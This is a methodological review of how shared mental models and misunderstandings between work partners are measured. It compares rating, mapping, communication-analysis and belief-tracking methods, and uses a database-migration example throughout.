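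Pathfinder's settings can change the similarity score. The program can measure a route by adding up its steps, as above, or by taking only the longest step. With the ratings in the table, adding up the steps leaves the engineer with 6 links and the partner with 5, of which they share 5, for a similarity of 0.83. Taking the longest step leaves them with 5 and 3, of which they share 3, for a similarity of 0.60. A Pathfinder score reported without its settings is therefore hard to compare with any other.

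Similarity scores are also easier to interpret if the analyst knows what unrelated answers would score. The average similarity in Lim and Klein's teams was 0.20 for both taskwork and teamwork, which they interpret as 20% of the structure being shared. In the one eight-man team for which they report every pair's scores, four pairs had slightly negative correlations between their ratings but Pathfinder similarities between 0.11 and 0.17. If that team is typical, 0.20 is not far above what two people with unrelated views would score. An analyst can estimate this baseline by shuffling the concepts, as in QAP.

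Apart from the baseline, the two calculations largely agree. Lim and Klein compared them on 74 pairs of soldiers from five teams, and the scores correlated at 0.88 on average.

### Whether similar partners perform better

Mathieu and colleagues' *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) did the most to establish paired ratings. Fifty-six pairs of students flew a series of missions in a flight-combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately rated how concepts about the task and about the team were related. Pairs with more similar ratings later worked together better and performed better, and Mathieu and colleagues attributed the whole link between similarity and performance to better teamwork.

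These effects seem to have been small. Lim and Klein say the direct relationship between similarity and performance was not significant. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus list a single study of 56 groups that used QAP-type scores, very probably this one, and give its correlations as 0.17 with teamwork and 0.14 with performance. Neither is statistically significant, because a sample of 56 requires a correlation of about 0.26.

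Lim and Klein studied 71 infantry teams outside the laboratory. The similarity of team members' mental models correlated with performance at 0.29 for taskwork and 0.21 for teamwork. Differences between the three battalions, which had different commanders, trainers and assessors, accounted for 29% of the variation in performance. The similarity and accuracy of taskwork models together explained a further 19%, and those of teamwork models 10%.

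DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 23 studies, covering 1,511 teams, to find out whether the measurement method affects the results. They looked separately at team process (activities such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up) and at how well the team did its task. Across all methods, similarity correlated with process at 0.22 and with performance at 0.33. These figures and those in the table are corrected for random measurement error, so they are slightly higher than the observed correlations.

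| Method of elicitation | Process | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Paired ratings | 0.27 (6 results) | 0.23 (9 results) |
| Concept maps or card sorts | 0.17 (3 results) | 0.31 (6 results) |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 (5 results) | 0.39 (6 results) |
| Cognitive maps | Only one study | 0.56 (2 results) |

The methods rank in nearly the opposite order for process and performance. Paired ratings have the strongest link with process but the weakest with performance. Questionnaires, which asked about the work itself and did not record how the answers fitted together, have no link with process on average but a fairly strong one with performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that similarity predicts performance whichever method researchers use, but predicts teamwork only if the method captures the structure of people's knowledge.

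That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the data. Results from the questionnaire studies of process varied so much that the expected range for a new study runs from −0.52 to 0.43, so an average near zero doesn't show that questionnaires never predict process. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also describe the difference between paired ratings and concept maps as clear because the confidence intervals do not overlap. But the interval they give for paired ratings runs from 0.27 to 0.27, which is too narrow for a sample of 271 teams. With ordinary sampling error, the uncorrected correlations would range from roughly 0.15 to 0.33 for paired ratings and from 0.05 to 0.27 for concept maps and card sorts, which overlap heavily.

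The figure of 0.56 for cognitive maps comes from only 47 teams. Because the methods were generally used on different teams, some of the apparent effect of method may come from the tasks or the people. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus themselves advise against reading much into particular comparisons. A better test would use several methods on the same teams.

### Whether the methods agree with one another

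*Evaluating shared mental model measures* compares three methods for measuring shared mental models. The researchers put 192 psychology students into 96 pairs to play a fighter-plane game. After practising alone and together, the students described the same eight concepts using a concept map, paired ratings and a causal map, without talking to each other, and then flew a mission as a pair. If all three methods measure how much of a mental model two people share, a pair that scores as similar on one should also score as similar on the others.

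Scores from paired ratings, causal maps and concept maps hardly agreed. The strongest correlation, between paired ratings and causal maps, was −0.26, so one score accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other. The minus sign indicates agreement, because similar partners score high on one measure (a correlation) and low on the other (a distance). Concept map scores did not correlate significantly with either.

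The researchers then paired every student with everyone except their real partner, making 18,240 artificial pairs. The methods should agree as well for these pairs as for real ones, since strangers' descriptions can also be similar or different. The relationship between paired ratings and causal maps was even weaker, at −0.16. The number of pairs makes this figure look more precise than it is, because each student appears in 190 of them.

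The researchers applied the distance ratio to the paired ratings and the correlation to the causal maps to separate the effect of the questions from that of the formulas. Two formulas applied to the same ratings gave much more similar results than one formula applied to different kinds of ratings. The questions people answer therefore affect the result more than the formula used to calculate similarity.

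This makes sense if the questions draw on different kinds of knowledge. Partners could agree about which steps belong together but disagree about their order, or agree about the order but disagree about which steps affect others. The researchers suggest that concept maps may be better suited to knowledge of procedures and paired ratings to knowledge of facts.

Careless or uncertain answers would also produce low agreement. Everyone did the causal map last, and the researchers acknowledge that fatigue may have affected it. They doubt that students failed to understand the game, since only 12 of the 88 pairs with usable results crashed. But students could have learned to stay in the air after a short practice without forming settled views about how eight concepts relate.

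Resick, Murase and colleagues (2010), in *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, found a similar problem in larger teams. Fifty-six teams of four students governed a city in the computer game SimCity, with each member responsible for an area such as finance or public works. An earthquake struck the city halfway through. The students later assessed the same ten decisions in three ways. They rated how closely the two decisions in each of the 45 pairs were related, ranked the decisions by priority, and rated the importance of each decision on its own. Resick and colleagues used Pathfinder to turn the paired ratings into networks.

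| Methods compared | Correlation of similarity scores | Correlation of accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and rankings | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Networks and importance ratings | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Rankings and importance ratings | 0.02 | 0.37 |

The accuracy scores compare each member's answers with those of three experts. Two methods can give moderately consistent results for which teams are similar but completely different results for which are accurate, or vice versa. Some comparisons had complete data for as few as 40 teams, so the individual figures are imprecise, but none is high enough to treat two methods as interchangeable.

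Only the networks predicted how well the teams performed. The networks' similarity and accuracy scores together explained an extra 12% of the variation in how fast teams dealt with the city's urgent needs after the earthquake, and 11% of the variation in its final population. Accuracy accounted for most of this, and similarity had no significant effect of its own on either outcome. However, accuracy was more closely linked to fast adaptation in teams whose members had dissimilar networks.

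The timing of the questions weakens the result for adaptation. The teams answered them after two of the three rounds that followed the earthquake, and by then many would already have dealt with the urgent needs. Teams that responded well may have learned which decisions belonged together by making those decisions. The final population is a fairer test because the teams still had one round left when they answered.

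### Changing instruments partway through

Suppose the analyst measures the engineer and the partner with paired ratings in the first week and switches to a concept map in the second. If similarity falls, their mental models may have diverged, or the new questions may have revealed an existing disagreement. The analyst can't tell which from the two scores. A conversion formula wouldn't help, because when methods agree as little as they did in the fighter-plane study, a pair's score on one barely predicts its score on another.

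Changing only the formula is less serious than changing the questions if the analyst has kept the original ratings and can use them to recalculate the earlier scores. An analyst who kept only a correlation cannot work out a distance from it. Recalculation can't help when the questions change, because nobody knows how the partners would have answered the new ones in the first week.

A long project should fix the concepts, the wording, the scale, the formula and any Pathfinder settings at the start. If any of these has to change, the partners should complete the old and new instruments in the same session, and the analyst should start a new series of scores rather than join it to the old one. Scores from different measures are not directly comparable between studies either. Partners who score 0.6 on Pathfinder do not necessarily organise their knowledge more similarly than partners whose ratings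 correlate at 0.4.

### Feeling aligned

A shortcut is to ask partners how much they think they share an understanding. Perceived-similarity questionnaires do this by having people rate general statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Van Rensburg and colleagues built one from items in earlier research and tested it on four samples. Its 20 items cover five subjects: equipment, carrying out the task, interaction, the team's members and what they know, and timing.

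Such a questionnaire is practical because people can complete it in a few minutes, nobody has to analyse the task first, and the same items work for a surgical team or a software team. Perceptions can also matter in their own right. Van Rensburg and colleagues cite research in which perceived similarity was associated with a team's viability (its capacity to keep working together), while measured similarity was associated with performance.

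But people can be wrong about how much they share, as the engineer and the partner were, and van Rensburg and colleagues warn that the scores can then falsely indicate agreement. A high score could mean that partners are aligned or that neither has noticed a divergence. A low score is more useful, since partners who feel out of step can usually start by discussing why.

Research on individual situation awareness also gives reason to doubt self-ratings. *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness* (Endsley, 2020) brings together studies that compared people's ratings of their own awareness with their answers to factual probes. The most common rating method is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which people fill in after the task. According to the summary of the evidence in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, some studies found moderate correlations between SART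 and probe scores, but most found no significant correlation. Results for other self-rating scales were mixed.

According to Endsley, self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. Studies have found that awareness ratings correlate with confidence and SART scores correlate with a standard measure of workload. The outcome can also influence ratings made afterwards. A pair whose migration went smoothly may remember having understood it well, even if they were lucky.

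As with Endsley's comparison of SAGAT and SPAM, this evidence calls for caution because Endsley devised SAGAT and because counting significant results can miss real correlations in small studies. It gives no reason to accept self-ratings in place of a test, though it doesn't show that they are worthless.

*Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness* reports that only four of 40 hospital triage nurses earned a good score, which required getting all four parts of a SAGAT assessment right. Twenty of the 40 were very or extremely confident, so at least 16 had high confidence without a good score. Most of the 40 got two or three parts right, so many of the confident nurses may have been partly correct.

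These studies concern one person's awareness of a situation. The problem is probably worse with partners, because to judge whether the two agree, the engineer has to know their own view and also guess the partner's, and that guess is likely to rest on the same tick that misled the engineer. A perceived-similarity questionnaire is therefore best used alongside a structural measure or factual questions. Partners who feel closely aligned but give different answers should be looked at first, because they are the least likely to discover the difference themselves.

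## Looking for drift in patterns of communication

Ratings and freeze probes interrupt partners' work, but an analyst can collect weeks of messages that partners send anyway, without asking them anything. *Measuring Speech Flow of Co-located and Distributed Command and Control Teams* (Kiekel, Gorman and Cooke) compares team talk to a think-aloud protocol, in which people voice their thoughts as they work. The methods in this section look for drift in the kinds of messages partners send, how similar the content is, and who speaks to whom and when. They don't try to work out what each partner believes.

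Much of the evidence comes from a single simulated task, which *Using Team Communication to Understand Team Cognition* (Cooke, Gorman and colleagues, 2005) describes in detail. Three people operate an uncrewed aircraft to photograph targets. One plans the route, one flies and one works the camera, and each has information the others need. They talk over headsets during missions of up to 40 minutes. Cooke and colleagues had 67 transcripts from their first experiment. Their third and fourth experiments each had 20 teams, which flew seven missions in the third and five in the fourth. Some of these teams shared a room and others worked apart.

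### Coding the messages

The traditional method is to transcribe the talk, split it into turns or complete thoughts, and label each one by its purpose. Cooke and colleagues used a scheme Bowers and others had developed for flight crews. These are its main codes, with examples from the database move.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A direct or indirect question | "Is payments done?" |
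| Acknowledgement | A minimal reply | "Yes." |
| Response | A reply that adds information | "Yes, but the check timed out." |
| Fact | A statement about how things are | "I've copied 31 tables." |
| Action | An instruction to do something now | "Start the next copy." |
| Planning | A statement about later work | "We'll check the rest tomorrow." |

In the first experiment, teams performed better when more of their talk consisted of acknowledgements (a correlation of 0.34) or facts (0.32). They performed worse when more of it consisted of responses (−0.32) or expressions of uncertainty (−0.46), and when one question more often followed another (−0.41). The 67 transcripts include several missions by each team, so they are weaker evidence than transcripts from 67 separate teams would be. Questions may also be a symptom of a difficult mission rather than a cause of poor performance.

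These codes would not have exposed the problem with the payments table. The engineer's question would be coded as uncertainty and the partner's "yes" as acknowledgement, which looks like a normal exchange. The longer reply in the table would have saved the data, but it belongs to a category that was associated with worse performance.

One distinction that bears more directly on divergence is between requested and volunteered information. Volunteering a useful fact requires some idea of what the other person needs. If the partners volunteer 30 facts and request 10 in the first week, then volunteer 15 and request 15 in the second, the ratio of volunteered to requested facts has fallen from 3 to 1, and they may be losing track of each other's needs.

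Clarifications ("Do you mean copied or checked?") and repairs ("No, I've only copied it") are even more direct, because a repair corrects a misunderstanding. The Bowers scheme groups clarifications with all other questions, so an analyst would have to add codes for them. But a count of repairs includes only the misunderstandings that partners discovered, so a week without repairs could mean that there were no misunderstandings or that nobody noticed them.

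Coding is also slow. Cooke and colleagues cite a study that needed 28 hours of transcription and coding for each hour of talk. Two of their own coders labelled the same 12 transcripts, and on average 70% of the codes that either coder gave a turn were given by both (a kappa of 0.62). A program that copied codes from the most similar turns in other transcripts scored 63% on the same measure against the coders' combined labels (a kappa of 0.53), and took less than a minute for an hour of talk. The analyst still needs a hand-coded sample to check the labels from such a program or from a modern language model.

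### Measuring how similar the talk is

Latent semantic analysis (LSA), the method behind that program, compares the content of messages without needing codes. It counts how often each word occurs in each passage of a large collection of texts about the job, giving more weight to words with specific meanings. It then compresses this table of counts, usually to between 100 and 300 dimensions. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar coordinates, so two messages can be close even if they share no words.

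Each message becomes a list of numbers, called a vector. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cosine = sum of the products of matching numbers / (length of one vector × length of the other)

The vectors below are invented and have only three dimensions.

| Message | Vector |
|---|---|
| "The payments copy is done" | (2, 2, 1) |
| "Payments is finished" | (2, 1, 2) |
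| "I'm leaving at six" | (1, −2, 2) |

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers, which is 3 for each of these vectors. The products for the first two messages add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so their cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. For the first and third messages, the products add up to 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the messages are unrelated.

Cooke and colleagues used cosines to estimate how well a team had performed from its transcript alone. They found the ten most similar transcripts from other teams and averaged those teams' scores, giving closer transcripts more weight. The estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.76 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the third. When they predicted the third experiment's scores using only transcripts from the fourth, the correlation was 0.66. The results depended on the number of dimensions, though. In the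 third experiment, the correlation was 0.74 with 300 dimensions but only 0.11 with 100.

The same technique could also distinguish hard missions, which had 20 targets, from easy ones, which had nine. It classified 92% of transcripts correctly in the third experiment and 97% in the fourth, even without the targets' names. Always guessing "easy" would have been right for about 53% and 80%. Cooke and colleagues concede that LSA may have picked up how much the teams talked rather than what they talked about, since the length of a message's vector correlated at 0.94 with its number of words. Teams also performed worse on hard missions, so LSA may have predicted performance partly by recognising the type of mission.

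Text embeddings now do the same job as LSA. They are vectors produced by neural networks that have learned from large amounts of text which words tend to go together. Newer embeddings also take account of word order, so they can distinguish "copied, not checked" from "checked, not copied". LSA gives both phrases the same vector because they contain the same words.

In *Expressly Different*, Lix, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) studied discursive diversity, which is how much the meanings that team members convey differ from one another. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they used word embeddings to analyse more than 800,000 Slack messages from over 400 people in 117 teams of freelancers working on technology projects. Discursive diversity fluctuated a great deal over a team's life. It was associated with better performance when the next milestone was distant, but worse performance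 as the milestone approached. The published version, *Aligning Differences*, proposes that high-performing teams can adjust how alike their thinking is.

The threshold for flagging differences in what partners talk about should therefore vary with the stage of the work. The engineer and the partner can usefully talk about different things while one plans the new server and the other copies tables. The same difference would be more worrying on the afternoon before they wipe the old server.

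### Building a team's model from its discussions

A more ambitious approach is to reconstruct the organisation of a team's knowledge from what its members say. *Estimating the Accuracy of Team Mental Models Through Transition-Phase Information-Sharing* (Pearman, 2025) did this with discussions from the periods when teams plan or review their work. The language model DeBERTa converted the talk into vectors, and a statistical method grouped these into a network of topics. Neural graph matching then compared this network with a reference network. Because this technique can compare networks that differ in size and content, teams don't have to stick to a fixed list of concepts.

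Pearman calculated two scores. Focus is the proportion of on-task to off-task knowledge in the discussion, and completeness is the extent to which the discussion covers the topics in the reference network. The matching results correlated positively with experts' judgements. Focus was generally unrelated to performance. Teams did better on tasks where their discussions were more complete than usual for them, but teams with lower average completeness improved more over time, which Pearman had not expected.

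The method's main limitation for measuring divergence is that it produces one network for the whole team. If the partner mentions the timeout and the engineer isn't listening, the topic still counts as covered. An analyst could build a separate network from each partner's messages and compare the two, but this would need its own validation. It would also miss anything a partner knows but never mentions.

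### Who speaks to whom, and when

Flow measures ignore the words. In the aircraft task, each person pressed a different button to speak to each teammate, so a computer could log the speaker, the listener and the duration. The total amount of talk is not very informative. Cooke and colleagues cite some studies in which better teams talked more and others that did not find this. *Some Promising Results of Communication-Based Automatic Measures of Team Cognition* (Kiekel, Cooke and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes static data, such as these totals, from sequential data, which preserve the order of events. The three measures that Kiekel and colleagues later applied to the third experiment all use sequence in some way.

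CHUMS measures how stable a team's communication is. It calculates each person's share of the talk in each minute of a mission, then groups minutes with statistically similar shares. Each group is a distinct pattern, and more patterns mean less stability.

ProNet uses the Pathfinder program to find recurring sequences. Here the program links events, such as the planner finishing a message or the pilot starting one, and the distances between them are based on how often one event follows another. ProNet can identify chains in which the photographer speaks after the planner, or in which one person interrupts another.

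The third measure, dominance, compares how well each person's amount of talk predicts the other's soon afterwards:

dominance of X over Y = ln(R² for X predicting Y / R² for Y predicting X)

If the two R² values are 0.20 and 0.10, dominance is ln 2, or about 0.69. Zero means equal influence, and a negative number means Y leads.

Kiekel and colleagues tested these measures by cutting the link from the planner to the pilot for five minutes during the sixth mission. The pilot could still speak to the planner. Teams used more patterns of communication than in the mission before. The pilot spoke after the planner less often, while exchanges from planner to photographer and from photographer to pilot became more common. This suggests that teams were sending the planner's information through the photographer, although of these three changes in sequence, only the increase from photographer to pilot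 was significant at the 5% level. Because the time of the cut depended on each team's route, the researchers had to compare whole missions, so they did not test detection in real time.

Teams with more stable communication tended to perform better. By the fourth mission, the number of patterns accounted for 29% of the variation in performance in the third experiment and 18% in the fourth, though the result from the fourth experiment was not significant at the 5% level. But in the third experiment, teams that worked apart performed about as well as teams in the same room, even though they had more patterns on several missions, so unstable communication can be a reasonable response to circumstances.

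A pair has only one channel, so someone analyzing the database move would have to rely on other features, such as who starts each exchange, how quickly the other partner replies and how long the gaps are.

### Flagging a disturbance as it happens

A real-time monitor calculates a score over a moving window, such as the last eight messages, and raises an alarm when it changes sharply. One such score is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the mix of messages is:

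entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the proportion of messages of each type. If half of the eight messages are updates and half are acknowledgements, the entropy is 1 bit. If there are two each of updates, acknowledgements, questions and corrections, it is 2 bits. To capture disorder in the sequence as well as the mix, the analyst can count pairs of consecutive messages instead of single ones.

*Measuring Real-Time Team Cognition During Team Training* studied medical teams and submarine crews in simulated scenarios and found significant reorganisations in every team's communication that corresponded to challenging events. To help identify which members had contributed to these changes, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how much one person's communication reveals about another's.

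Foltz (2008) reports a system that analysed what teams said during virtual and live convoy training. Its scores agreed significantly with experts' ratings of the teams, and it could identify a majority of the critical incidents. For a working pair, missed incidents matter, and so do false alarms, because people stop responding to a monitor that interrupts them for no reason. Both kinds of error are easy to count in training, where staff know when they have introduced a problem, but harder to count in a case like the database move, where nobody knew there was an incident to detect.

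### Planting an obstacle

Researchers can create a disturbance rather than wait for one, and watch how the team handles it. Gorman, Cooke and Winner devised a procedure for this called Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST). Observers record who notices an obstacle first-hand, who tells whom, who acts with whom, and whether the team overcomes it. They compare this record with the best available response.

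Cooke and colleagues applied CAST to 19 teams during the cut in the radio link. The table pairs that exercise with a possible version for the database move, which would use a disposable test server.

| What observers record | Aircraft task | Database move |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices | Which members notice the broken link themselves | Whether the partner sees that a test table has failed its check |
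| Who tells whom | Which members discuss the broken link | Whether the partner tells the engineer |
| Who acts | Whether the planner sends information through the photographer | Whether the engineer postpones wiping the test server |
| The result | Whether the pilot gets the information | Whether the test data survive |

More communication does not always lead to a higher score. One team got past the obstacle in the ideal way, with the planner sending information to the pilot through the photographer. Another team also got past it, but its photographer relayed messages in both directions, even though the pilot could still speak to the planner directly. The photographer became so preoccupied with relaying that the team missed a target.

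CAST tests whether information reaches the person who needs it, which a freeze probe at a single moment cannot do. But one obstacle tests only one communication route. A partner who reports a failed check on a test table might not report a check they chose to skip. A planted failure may also prompt both partners to recheck other tables, which is a form of reactivity.

### Knowledge or activity

CAST reflects a different view of what team cognition is. *Team Cognition as Interaction* sets out the theory of interactive team cognition, which holds that a team's cognition is an activity carried out through its members' interactions. Researchers who accept this should measure cognition at the level of the team and in the context of its work, instead of adding up what individuals know. Cooke, Gorman and Kiekel describe measures of individual knowledge as "in the head" and measures of team interaction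 as "between the heads".

The aircraft experiments give the theory some support. Teams rerouted information around the broken link without specific training, and most of their patterns of communication emerged from working together. Cooke and colleagues also report that shared mental models had explained little of the variation in performance on this task, although they accept that teams need some basic understanding of the task and of each other.

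One reason to measure knowledge is that shared knowledge is thought to help team members coordinate when communication is difficult, as Cooke and colleagues explain in their 2000 review. Knowing what a team does and doesn't understand also helps a trainer decide what to teach. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that teams whose members have similar knowledge tend to perform better. The 2005 report acknowledges that little can be said about patterns of talk without separate measures of performance, awareness or knowledge.

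Cooke is the lead author of work on both approaches, which help with different practical questions. The engineer can't learn from a count of speech patterns which belief to correct before wiping the server. But finding that both partners hold the same correct beliefs on Tuesday doesn't show whether news of a failed check on Wednesday would pass from one to the other.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, try to combine the two views in a theoretical framework for teams of people and AI systems. Each partner has its own understanding of the situation, and the partners exchange parts of their understanding to form a team understanding that guides their actions. As in theories of distributed situation awareness, the partners' individual understandings need only be compatible. An analyst using this approach would examine the exchanges as well as each partner's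 understanding.

### What the talk leaves uncertain

The aircraft experiments also measured members' knowledge, so they offer a test of how well patterns of talk reflect it. The results are discouraging. In the third experiment, teams whose members had more similar taskwork knowledge used less task-specific language, but only when they shared a room. The fourth experiment weakly supported a similar relationship. Neither the stability of communication nor its sequences predicted how accurate members' knowledge was, and the total amount of talk was unrelated to how similar that knowledge was.

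Cooke and colleagues measured situation awareness by asking, during each mission, how many targets the team would manage to photograph. Two LSA measures of the talk, one of task-specific language and one of how long topics lasted, did not predict how accurate the answers were. Teams with fewer patterns of communication gave more accurate answers when they answered as a group, but not when members answered individually. The researchers often counted results as significant at the 10% level and ran dozens of tests, so some of the positive findings are probably due to chance.

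Similar wording can also hide a difference in meaning. If the engineer and the partner both write "payments is done", the cosine is 1, even if one means copied and the other means checked. An analyst could in principle train a separate embedding on each person's messages to see whether "done" tends to appear near "copied" for one and "checked" for the other, but two people are unlikely to write enough in three days for this to work.

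Communication also changes when the work changes. Once the partners finish copying tables and start checking them, they will use different words and ask different questions, even if they understand each other as well as before. It is fairer to compare their communication with that in the same phase of an earlier job, or with that of other pairs in the same phase.

Silence is the hardest signal to interpret. Partners may be quiet because they understand each other perfectly, because they haven't noticed a serious misunderstanding, or because they are busy. Teams in the aircraft task talked less on hard missions, although earlier studies disagree about whether a heavy workload reduces or increases talk. Any of these three causes could explain a quiet afternoon before the engineer wipes the old server.

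Cooke and colleagues suggest starting with measures that take little effort, such as word counts and flow, and analysing content only when these turn up something interesting. For a pair at work, the next step would be to question the partners separately about the part of the job where the pattern changed. Some questioning should also be scheduled for times when the messages look normal, because the exchange about the payments table looked normal too.

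## Inferring each partner's beliefs from words and actions

Patterns of communication may show that something has changed between partners, but not which belief needs correcting. An analyst can find that belief without stopping the work by listing what each partner appears to believe, updating the lists after every message or action, and comparing them. The lists usually also cover goals, which are outcomes a partner wants, and commitments, which are actions a partner has agreed to take. For example, an engineer who says the old server should be gone by Friday is stating a goal, while "I'll wipe it at six" is a commitment.

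Every entry is an inference, so a list can be wrong even if the analyst has read every message.

### Keeping and comparing the lists

In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025) use a form with nine fields to annotate each utterance. Two fields record what each partner believes, and two record what each believes the other believes. Four cover the partners' goals and commitments, and the last records any belief both clearly share. The annotator writes "no change" in every field the utterance does not affect.

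The fields for beliefs about the other person matter because partners act on those beliefs. On the third morning, the engineer believed the partner knew the payments check had finished, so saw no reason to ask about it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that recording beliefs about beliefs makes it possible to represent this kind of silent divergence, in which people carry on as if they had understood each other.

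A program can then apply fixed rules to work out what the partners have in common. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026), two annotators marked whether each speaker currently accepted, doubted or rejected each statement about the task. A program used these marks to update the group's common ground, the set of beliefs its members mutually recognise. If someone doubted a shared belief, the program temporarily stopped counting them among those who shared it. If someone rejected it, the program deleted it. Anything a person could see counted as something they believed. This assumption is risky for long work, because a warning can scroll past on a screen unnoticed.

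Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, sort the mismatches between such lists into four types:

- **Contradiction:** one partner believes something and the other believes the opposite.
- **Omission:** one partner's list lacks something that is on the other's, and that their role suggests they should know.
- **False belief:** a belief conflicts with the reference state.
- **Unsupported belief:** neither the reference state nor the other partner's list confirms or contradicts a belief.

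The table marks up a slightly longer version of the conversation about payments. The reference state is the server's logs.

| What happens | Engineer's list | Partner's list | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner skips the payments check and doesn't mention it | Nothing about the check | Payments is unchecked | Omission |
| The engineer asks, "Is payments done?" and the partner says, "Yes" | Payments has been checked | Payments is unchecked | Contradiction |
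| The partner adds, "And last night's backup ran." The logs show that it failed | The backup ran | The backup ran | False belief, held by both |
| The engineer says, "Nobody will need the old server tonight" | Nobody will need it | No change | Unsupported belief |

The types can overlap. For example, the engineer's belief about payments contradicts the partner's and is also false. As with the five outcomes for paired answers, only a comparison with the reference state reveals a shared error, such as the one about the backup.

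The first two rows also depend on knowing what the partner did. An annotator with only the transcript would see a question and a "yes" and probably write that both partners believed payments was finished.

In their 2025 paper, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz rank contradictions as the most severe type and omissions as the least, although they weight all four types equally in their results. But in their 2026 paper, they argue that omissions do the most harm when the consequences are irreversible. The 2026 argument fits the database move better, because wiping the old server is permanent.

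### Discrepancies in 20 pairs

In Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's 2026 study, 20 pairs played a video game in which they had to find and photograph objects from a tower. One partner, the Spotter, could read descriptions of the objects but could not see far. The other, the Photographer, had binoculars but relied on the Spotter to know what to look for. Each pair played four eight-minute levels of roughly equal difficulty. A language model transcribed the conversations, people checked the transcripts, and a second language-model system identified the discrepancies.

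The system found 1,447 discrepancies, between 44 and 176 per pair. They averaged about 18 per level, or one every 27 seconds. Most were omissions. False and unsupported beliefs were rare, and each pair usually had no more than two of either in a level.

The task encourages omissions because the Spotter starts with all the descriptions and the Photographer with none. The system also infers what people know from what they have said, so a Photographer who has understood an instruction but not repeated it may appear to have missed it.

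Kowalyshyn and Scheutz then predicted each pair's discrepancy count in the fourth level by averaging its counts in the first three. For a pair with counts of 10, 14 and 12, the prediction would be 12. Predicted and actual counts correlated at 0.56, so the predictions accounted for about 31% of the variation between pairs.

This correlation does not show that early misunderstandings lead to later ones. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge that stable differences between pairs could explain it. Suppose one pair talks constantly and has about 40 discrepancies in every level, while another says little and has about 12. The counts from the first three levels would predict the fourth very well even if every misunderstanding disappeared when a level ended. One pair's count fell sharply in the third level and rose again in the fourth, which suggests that its usual count was a better guide than its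 most recent one.

A stronger test would be whether a pair with more discrepancies than usual in one level also has more than usual in the next. It would need to account for how much the pair said, because each utterance is another chance to record a discrepancy.

The evidence that these discrepancies affect performance comes from only two pairs. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz scored each pair on how many details of three targets it confirmed seeing. One pair earned 8 of 19 points and the other 5, and neither found the hardest target. The lower-scoring pair also had more discrepancies, which Kowalyshyn and Scheutz present as validation of the system. But even if discrepancies had nothing to do with performance, the pair with more of them would score lower about half the time. The scores also can't show whether any particular discrepancy was real.

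### Language models as annotators

Filling in nine fields for every utterance is slow work for a person. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025) tested whether language models could do it on six recorded dialogues with 1,142 utterances. In each dialogue, a searcher walked through a building while a director elsewhere gave directions from a map that was partly wrong.

Three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and a small version of Google's Gemma) and two people annotated the transcripts. People made the reference lists by watching video from the searcher's head camera and the director's screen. A language model then compared each annotator's lists with the reference lists. The discrepancies in this study are therefore the annotators' apparent mistakes, not differences between the searcher and the director.

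| Annotator | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 |
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 |
| Gemma | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 |
| People without video | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 |

The unsupported beliefs are mostly inventions, which are plausible-sounding beliefs or goals with no basis in the dialogue or the video. Claude Sonnet 4 produced about 1.3 of these per utterance, compared with 0.2 for people. When the searcher said only "yes", Gemma added a belief about where a platform and a cubicle were. When the director hesitated mid-sentence, o3-mini attributed to the director a new goal of confirming the surroundings.

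People invented less but had more contradictions than any of the models. Some of the errors therefore reflect how hard it is to follow a search without seeing the building.

The judges also made mistakes. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked their findings by hand for the first dialogue.

| Judge | Whose lists it judged | Reported discrepancies that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Its own | 12% |
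| Gemma | Its own | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Its own | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The people's | 48% |

Nearly half of the mistakes Claude attributed to people in that dialogue were not mistakes. The check covered only the discrepancies the judges reported, so it does not show how many they missed.

Each model judged its own lists, so we can't tell from the counts whether a model annotated well or judged leniently. Gemma's single omission could mean its lists left out almost nothing, or that it hardly ever noticed omissions when judging. A fairer comparison would use the same judge for every annotator, as Kowalyshyn and Scheutz recommend, and have people check a sample of its decisions from every dialogue.

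### Misunderstandings in ordinary conversations

Researchers can look for moments when a misunderstanding surfaces, instead of tracking every belief. Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, using 200 online chats in which one person helped another fix a problem with the Ubuntu operating system. They looked for friction, a disruption that occurs because two people have different ideas of what they have already established. In one chat, the helper assumed the other person could use a basic command, and learned otherwise when that person asked what to type. An ordinary question about something new does not count as friction.

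About 61% of the chats contained friction (53% of those that solved the problem and 64% of the rest). Sarkar and colleagues describe the link between friction and success as significant, but a gap this large in 200 chats would arise by chance about one time in seven. Chats with friction averaged 49 messages, compared with 20 for those without. Friction may have prolonged the chats, or longer chats may have had more opportunities for friction.

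How people responded to friction may matter more than whether it occurred. In a closer study of 70 chats, people ignored 31% of their partner's explicit requests to clear up a misunderstanding in chats that made no progress, compared with 23% in the other chats. This difference is also too small to be conclusive with only 111 requests.

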